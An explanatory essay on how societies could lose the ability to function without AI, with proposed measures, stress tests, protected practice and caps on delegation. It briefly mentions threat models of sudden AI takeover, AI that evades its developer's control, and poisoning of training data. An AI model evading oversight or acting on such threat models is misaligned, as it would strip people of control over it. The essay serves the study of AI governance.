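By 1995, GPS satellites could locate a ship to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant, which measures the angles of stars, might be off by 1.5 miles. The Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) reports that the US Naval Academy cut its course on navigating by the stars in 1998 and that the fleet ended all training in it in 2006.

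The Navy began to train ships' navigators in celestial navigation again in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed lessons in 2015. Officers were worried about cyberattacks, and an instructor said of GPS that "there's no backup". No disaster had forced the change, since GPS had never been shut off. The order came from the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, according to the Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015).

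The Navy's return to celestial navigation also relied on the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it to new students. One of the academy's instructors shared his materials, and the Naval Academy still had its sextants. A private foundation had tried to keep in touch with the old navigators in case the country needed them, but it disbanded in 2002, and its founder told the Associated Press that they had "all passed away".

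The return was modest, with only three hours of classes, although nearly 600 midshipmen also got some exposure on summer cruises. A 2017 U.S. Naval Institute article criticized a similar problem in the Coast Guard, even though its rules required crews of its largest ships to stay proficient in celestial navigation. Most sextants were handled more for annual inventories than by officers on watch.

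### Why American voters went back to paper

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, in which voting machines failed to punch some ballots properly, the US government planned to spend $3 billion on better technology. By 2006, 44% of registered voters lived in places that relied mainly on electronic machines, according to The New York Sun's *Record Number of U.S. Voters To Use Paper Ballots*. Officials then grew tired of technical faults and worried about hackers, and thousands of touchscreens ended up in warehouses.

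The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that around 2014 about a quarter of voters still lived in places with no paper record of each vote. Russian cyberattacks on election systems in 2016 drew attention to the problem, and the federal government provided over $800 million to help states replace their equipment. The institute expected voters to cast about 98% of votes on paper in 2024.

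The benefit was soon obvious in Georgia, which counted every ballot by hand after the 2020 election and confirmed the result. The Brennan Center notes that a hand count would have been impossible there as recently as 2018.

Even so, the change took about 20 years and isn't quite finished. Sherman (2026), writing for PolitiFact, found that Louisiana was the only state whose machines still left no paper trail, after years of political infighting over replacing them. Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) puts the remaining paperless share at 4%.

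Most places didn't go back to counting ballots by hand. Votebeat's *Trump wants to 'go back to paper ballots.'* (2025) says that getting rid of the counting machines "would be another matter". Election officials kept the machines and added a record that people could check, just as the Navy kept GPS and added a few lessons in celestial navigation. Both regained some ability to cope without the technology but still depended on it day to day. People could likewise keep using AI while maintaining some ability to cope without it, which would be easier than using less of it.

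Some of the conditions that made these reversals possible also hold for AI. People still know how to do most work without it. But if every institution adopts AI at about the same time, there may be no equivalent of the Merchant Marine Academy still teaching the older skills.

To turn back, a society also needs the old methods to still work. A sextant still worked in 2015, and anyone can mark a ballot with a pen. But if engineers redesign a power grid around AI, with a million small batteries that need instructions every second, retired operators won't be able to run it even if they remember exactly how they ran the old one.

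The biggest difference is competition, since a company that gives up AI may lose customers to its rivals, while a county that returns to paper keeps its voters. Armies face similar pressure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military leaders to conclude that faster AI systems should replace human operators. They suggest that rival countries might each insist that the other keep people in control. Without such agreements, courts, election offices and other public bodies that don't compete for customers have the best chance of turning back.

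Both reversals also began with a fear of attack. The break-in at Hugging Face caused a similar fear about AI, but it drew attention to systems that misbehave. People may become most dependent on systems that work well and never frighten anyone.

### Who is resisting AI now?

Some people are already resisting. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, union campaigns, and attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. In July 2026, Narayanan told a conference of machine-learning researchers that there was already a political backlash, and warned that it would grow stronger if they simply accepted that AI would do much of their work. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter of 19 November 2026, *AI #195*, lists a protest at Anthropic that day and lawsuits meant to make AI companies stop.

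This supports Jedlička's view that people won't be passive. It is weaker evidence that they will turn back, and he says current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Much of the opposition is also about jobs or the danger of more advanced systems, so it could succeed and still leave people, including the protesters, dependent on the AI they already have.

### Would there be a warning?

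In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and co-authors described a possible early-warning signal. Near some thresholds, a system recovers more slowly from small shocks, because the forces that return it to normal are weakening.

Suppose a town's buses lose 100 passengers in a wet week. If the shortfall halves every month, only about six are still missing after four months. Closer to the threshold, the shortfall might shrink by just 10% a month, and 66 would still be missing after four months. New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded, so each month's passenger count depends more on the previous month's and fluctuates about twice as much, even if the weather is no worse. The council could notice these changes without knowing where the threshold is.

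In a study published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake. They gradually added predatory fish over three years, and warning signs appeared more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing. In a later study of Pueblo societies, Scheffer found a similar signal before four of five declines.

The fifth decline, which followed a sharp change in climate, shows one way the signal can fail. A large enough shock can push a system over the boundary while it still recovers quickly from small ones. The signal can also come too late if conditions change faster than the system responds. If skills take ten years to fade and AI improves every few months, people could cross a threshold before anyone had enough data to see a trend. Larger or longer-lasting shocks can also cause false alarms, because they can look like slower recovery.

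A point of no return that doesn't come from feedback may give no such warning. In the invented country with the 3.2-year deadline, engineers who studied how quickly it recovered from power cuts would have found nothing wrong.

Researchers could look for the signal in dependence on AI. For example, an employer could offer staff a better AI system for one week each year and record how long they took to return to their usual habits. If they took three days in the first year and three months in the fifth, they might be approaching a threshold. But the ordinary AI would also have improved, which could produce the same result.

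Nobody seems to have published such a measurement. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment in armed forces before its worst effects occur, but they say researchers first need a formal definition of disempowerment. They warn that people might not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority.

### How could anyone measure human influence?

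Kulveit and colleagues propose several things to track:

- In the economy, AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.
- In culture, how much popular content people create themselves, and how common and how deep their relationships with AI are.
- In politics, how complex laws have become, how much AI contributes to policy, courts and security, and whether democratic procedures still change what governments do.

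They also want to know how losses spread, for instance by tracking AI's role in lobbying.

Existing data and research cover parts of the problem but don't amount to a regular measure of how much influence people have left. Statisticians already publish labour's share of GDP, though Kulveit and colleagues want AI's share counted separately from labour's and capital's. They also call for closer monitoring of how AI systems influence their users. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is a start, but it covers only one company's product.

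Some of the proposed measures would be hard to interpret. Tax law, for example, was incomprehensible to most people long before AI. A manager who accepts everything an AI recommends would still count as a human decision-maker, unless someone checked how often the manager disagreed with the AI.

Even tracking how often people reject an AI's work might not show whether they are still checking it. Suppose judges used to reject 20% of the rulings that AI drafted for them and now reject 1%. Either the drafts have improved or the judges have stopped reading them carefully. To find out, a court could slip deliberate errors into a few drafts and count how many the judges caught.

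## Where should a limit be set if no single step crosses a line?

Suppose that each time an institution hands another task to AI, there is a 0.1% chance that this causes an irrecoverable loss of control. That may look acceptable for a useful task. But if institutions do this 1,000 times and the risks are independent, the chance that people keep control is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that they lose it. The figures are invented, but any small risk adds up like this if people take it often enough.

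Under the precautionary principle, very roughly, decision-makers shouldn't choose a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argues that the principle gives no clear answer here because it doesn't specify how many choices to consider together. It probably supports going ahead with a single deployment of AI, since the risk is tiny and the benefits may be large, but it would probably support caution about the whole series of deployments.

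Vredenburgh draws on Thoma's *Time for caution* (2022), which calls these cumulative risk cases. Officials might know they are close to the point where the principle calls for caution and still not stop, because that point is probably vague and one more deployment never seems to make the difference. The decisive pathway can have the same problem if each slightly more advanced AI system adds a little to the chance of a sudden takeover.

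One reply is that nobody should ignore a risk just because it is small. If losing control is as bad as losing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, then a 0.1% chance of it costs $100 billion. Few deployments are worth that much, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject most of them individually, without considering the series. This works when people know the size of each risk. But nobody can say whether a hospital's new scheduling software adds 0.1% to the risk or a millionth of that, and the answer depends on what every other institution has already handed over to AI.

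### Should past risks count?

A government could instead set a limit on the total risk. If it accepts a 5% chance of losing control, it can approve about 51 deployments that each carry a 0.1% risk. If nothing goes wrong, the next 51 also carry a 5% risk, so a government that looks only at future risk could approve those too, and then another 51.

Whether earlier steps should count toward a limit depends on how the harm arises. Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* compares two ways smoking might cause cancer. If each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing a dangerous mutation, the smoker faces the same choice every time. Standard theories of rational choice then allow a smoker with stable preferences only two options, never smoking or always smoking. If each cigarette instead adds a little damage to the lungs, the choices differ, and the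 smoker can rationally stop after a certain number.

Tenenbaum and Raffman find the "never or always" result hard to believe, since someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems sensible. Even if they are right, dependence on AI looks more like the gradual damage. When a power company's operators retire without replacements, the company still lacks them when the next proposal arrives. A government therefore has good reason to keep a running total, even if every earlier deployment went well.

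### How many grains make a heap?

One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that a million grains don't make a heap either. This is the sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the 4th century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes two main ways to resolve it. On one view, "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know, because it depends in an unknown way on how people use the word. On the other, more common view, there is no fact about which grain makes the difference. On both views, it is not fully true that adding one grain never makes a heap.

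The argument also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. People could make both mistakes about AI, some by arguing that total dependence is safe because each step towards it is safe, and others by arguing that spell-checkers are dangerous because total dependence is dangerous.

A vague word is different from a hidden threshold in the world. Whether people have a "realistic" chance of recovery is vague in much the same way as whether some wheat is a heap. But the town's bus service had a basin boundary at 400 passengers, and the difference between 390 and 410 didn't depend on what any word meant. So someone can consistently believe that "realistic" has no sharp boundary and that society has a sharp threshold.

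### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a person who wears a device that gives a constant electric shock, at first too weak to feel. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's version, she gets $100,000 each time she turns the device up one setting, and she can never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so taking the money always seems sensible. Eventually she is in unbearable pain and would gladly return all the money and pay extra to go back to the start.

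Quinn's solution is for the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point before she begins and keep to it, even though she will want to turn the dial once more when she gets there. A country could similarly decide now that AI may make at most half of the decisions in running its power grid, and refuse to reconsider when somebody proposes 51%.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object to solutions of this kind. Suppose she plans to stop at setting 25 but actually stops at 26. She is $100,000 richer and feels no worse, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman, who also defends sticking to a plan, thinks someone who abandons it at 25 has little reason to expect to keep to any later plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person knows the last setting is unacceptable and can expect to stop before reaching it.

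They compare her situation to writing a book. No particular hour of work is essential, but the author must put in enough hours to finish. An author who never finishes has acted irrationally over the whole period, even if no single afternoon spent reading the newspaper instead was a mistake. Rationality therefore requires her to stop at some acceptable point, but not at any particular one.

This is convincing for one person who remembers her choices, knows how each setting feels and controls the dial, although even individuals often leave long projects, such as books, unfinished. A government doesn't know which settings are acceptable, and a different person may control the dial after each election. Each minister can approve one more step and leave it to a successor to stop. Bratman's worry and the case for a fixed limit are therefore more persuasive for governments than for Quinn's self-torturer.

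Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets every earlier turn of the dial and doesn't expect another offer. He acts reasonably each time and still ends up in agony. A regulator that judges each AI system separately, with no record of what an industry has already handed over to AI, is in much the same position. The European Environment Agency similarly said in 2001 that regulation in general had traditionally dealt inadequately with cumulative effects.

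Better records could help detect changes too small to feel. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest that the self-torturer try the settings in different orders and note how she describes each one. If she called one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%, she would have evidence that the next setting is slightly worse, even though she can't feel the difference. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this matters to someone who only cares how she feels now. But a hospital should care about a small rise in its doctors' unaided error rate whether or not anyone feels it. It should also compare that rate with the one from before it introduced AI, because a comparison with last year might never show much change.

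### What if the threshold is unknown, or there isn't one?

Suppose officials believe there is a threshold somewhere between 40% and 80% of grid decisions made by AI, and consider every point in that range equally likely. Each percentage point beyond 40% has a 2.5% chance of crossing it. If crossing it would cost the country $100 billion, each point has an expected cost of $2.5 billion. If each point brings only $1 billion in benefits, the country should stop at 40%, even though the threshold is probably much higher.

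Now suppose the country keeps enough trained operators to turn back soon after crossing the threshold, so that crossing it would cost only $20 billion. The expected cost of each point falls to $0.5 billion, and the same reasoning would allow delegation to continue. Officials can therefore justify a higher limit by improving their ability to recover, even if they learn nothing about where the threshold is. They would have to maintain that ability, though, and a government that raised the limit before training the operators would risk crossing the threshold without being able to turn back quickly.

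If there is no threshold, people have to choose how much of their ability to recover they want to keep. The limit will be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 70, but a country without a speed limit would have more road deaths. With a definite number, drivers and police know what the rule is, and people can choose that number without believing that anything special happens at that speed.

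If recoverability declines smoothly, exceeding a limit on dependence by one point does little harm, so a charge for each extra point might be enough. If there is a threshold, one point could do enormous harm, and a firm ban is safer. A government that doesn't know which case it faces could charge for dependence at every level and also ban it beyond the lowest plausible threshold. Both the charge and the ban require someone to measure the level of dependence.

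### Who would keep count?

Kasirzadeh proposes different kinds of oversight for the two pathways. Oversight for the decisive pathway would follow the example of nuclear weapons control, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. One central body needs to detect the danger and act quickly, because a single system could affect everything at once.

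For the accumulative pathway, Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. An energy regulator might see that power companies rely on one AI supplier but not worry, because the supplier has a backup data centre. If the health and transport regulators reported the same supplier and backup, together they could see that one failure would disrupt all three sectors. Kasirzadeh would combine this network with central oversight of advanced AI in a tiered system, partly to connect work on social harms with work on catastrophic ones.

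The proposal sets no thresholds, so it leaves open when anybody should intervene. The three regulators might also agree that dependence on the supplier has gone too far and still be unable to intervene, if each can only punish companies that break the rules of its own sector and no company has broken them.

### What do current rules cover?

*California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, lists the scenarios the law covers, including a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

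SB 53's definition mostly covers events that could begin the decisive pathway. A country whose last grid operators retired over ten years could lose its ability to run the grid without any incident, so the definition wouldn't cover that loss.

An earlier draft had broader wording, covering harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though with a higher minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. "Course of conduct" might have included harm that one developer caused over several years. The draft would probably still have missed the accumulative pathway, because it required a dangerous capability, and dependence can build up around a model that only does useful work.

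New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a slow loss of skill involves no incident for them to report.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes a little closer. It calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as risks from weapons and cyberattacks. But it defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. People might be able to do all of that but still be unable to manage without the model. The list of risks isn't exhaustive, so a developer could add over-reliance. Even then, each developer would assess only its own models, and would have little information about how much society depends on all developers' models combined.

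AI companies' safety frameworks typically set capability thresholds. For example, if a model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must add stronger safeguards. This suits dangers that come with a new model, but dependence on AI can grow for years without a new model. An electricity company could lose all its human operators over a decade of using the same AI system, even though the system's capabilities never changed.

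None of these rules limits accumulated dependence on AI, partly because they apply to AI developers, who don't decide how many operators an electricity company trains. Energy, health and transport regulators are better placed to set such limits, since they already deal with the institutions that would have to keep people in practice.

### Stress tests with a safety margin

A stress test like those used on banks could set a limit even if no one knows where a threshold is. The invented country with a hidden deadline could at first last without AI for 2.5 times as long as it needed to train new workers. That ratio fell by a quarter each year and dropped below 1 after 3.2 years, when the deadline arrived.

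If a regulator had required a ratio of at least 2, the country would have failed the test after about nine months, well over two years before the deadline. The regulator wouldn't have needed accurate estimates, because the country would still have been safe at that point even if its true ratio had been only a little over half the estimate. The threshold of 2 is arbitrary, and a more cautious regulator could require 3.

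Testing institutions separately could make them look better prepared than they are. Suppose ten hospitals each plan to hire the same 50 agency nurses when their AI fails. Each hospital would pass a test on its own, but in a national failure they would have an average of five nurses each. The regulator would need to test them all against the same event.

A stress test on paper also depends on estimates from people who may never have done the work without AI. If a company says it could train new operators in two years, the regulator could ask it to train ten and see how long it takes. This would cost money every few years, and the company would probably prefer to spend it on something else.

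### Protected practice

Regulators could require staff to spend some of their time working without AI. How much output this loses depends on how much the AI helps. If AI makes a worker three times as productive, working without it one day in five cuts the week's output from 15 days' worth of unaided work to 13, a loss of 13%. If it makes the worker ten times as productive, the loss is 18%. At one day in five, the loss can't exceed 20%, however good the AI becomes.

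Practising without AI can harm patients as well as reduce output. If a doctor misses fewer cancers with AI, patients who come on the practice day get worse care. Hospitals could reduce this harm by having doctors practise on old scans with known results, or record their own judgement of a new scan before they see the AI's. Practice on old scans is safer but less realistic, since the doctor knows that nobody's life depends on it.

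It is also unclear how much practice people need. In Park and colleagues' simulations, compulsory practice slowed the loss of skill but did not prevent it. For many purposes, though, a country doesn't need everyone to stay in practice, and could instead pay a few hundred people to do the work full-time without AI and teach it to others, as the US Merchant Marine Academy kept teaching celestial navigation. A small reserve is much cheaper than practice for the whole workforce, but it helps only if the country can cope while the reserve trains everyone else.

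### Rehearsed operation without AI

An institution could also switch its AI off from time to time and carry on working without it. This may reveal problems that individual practice would not, such as a phone number stored only in the AI system or two departments that each assumed the other had the paper records.

Rehearsals could also replace accidents as a way of learning, since a planned outage can alarm people without requiring anyone to hope for a disaster. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade people to ban powerful AI. Vredenburgh doubts that waiting for one is a good strategy. As with the banks that ran down their reserves, a useful accident may not happen in time. A regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of an accident is also arguably using the victims as a mere means to protect everyone else.

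But planned outages can hurt people too, especially in a hospital. Managers will want to hold them on quiet days, announce them months ahead and bring in extra staff, but an institution that passes under those conditions may still be unable to cope with a real failure. Regulators could begin with easy rehearsals and gradually make them longer and less predictable. If an institution fails, regulators will be tempted to shorten the next rehearsal, but they should repeat the same one before allowing the institution to delegate more to AI.

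### Caps on delegation

A cap would limit how much of a critical function AI may perform. For example, a law might allow AI to decide at most half of all asylum claims. Officials could easily count the claims, but the staff who decide the other half might ask an AI what to do and copy its answer. To prevent this, an immigration office could withhold the AI's recommendation until staff have recorded their own decision.

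It also matters which half of the claims the AI gets. Offices would probably give it the easy ones and leave the difficult ones to experienced staff. New staff would then have no easy claims to learn on, and in 20 years there might be nobody experienced enough for the difficult ones. Assigning claims at random would avoid this and let the office compare the AI's decisions with those of its staff.

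Random assignment raises a moral problem, however. If the AI and the staff differ in how often they make mistakes, some people will wrongly lose their claims because chance gave them the less accurate one. The better the AI becomes, the harder it will be to justify giving some people worse decisions so that officials can stay in practice. A cap is easier to defend where the staff's mistakes are simple to correct, or where a second person checks every decision.

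### Would competitors cheat?

The most serious practical objection to all of these limits is that whoever evades them gains a competitive advantage. Suppose a rule on protected practice costs each hospital company $13 million a year. If inspectors catch one offender in 20 and fine it $10 million, a company that ignores the rule saves $13 million and can expect to pay an average of $500,000 in fines. At that rate of detection, the fine would have to exceed $260 million to remove the incentive.

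Inspecting every company would help, and so would directly testing whether employees can work without AI. A company can easily fill in time sheets saying that its staff spent Fridays working without AI, but it would find it much harder to fake the results if an inspector took away the computers of 20 randomly chosen employees and gave them a day's work.

Fines can't reach a competitor in another country. Suppose that whenever the self-torturer refuses to turn the dial, a rival gets the $100,000 and turns it for her. Her plan to stop at setting 25 would then be useless unless the rival also agreed to stop there. Exporters and armed forces may be in this position. If one country alone limits their use of AI, it could lose business or a war without making the world much less dependent on AI.

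Many critical functions don't have this problem. A power grid has no foreign rival trying to take its customers, and a regulator can let it recover the cost of training through electricity bills. If keeping 300 engineers in reserve cost $200,000 a year for each engineer, the total would be $60 million a year, which would add $2 to the average household's annual bill in a country with 30 million households.
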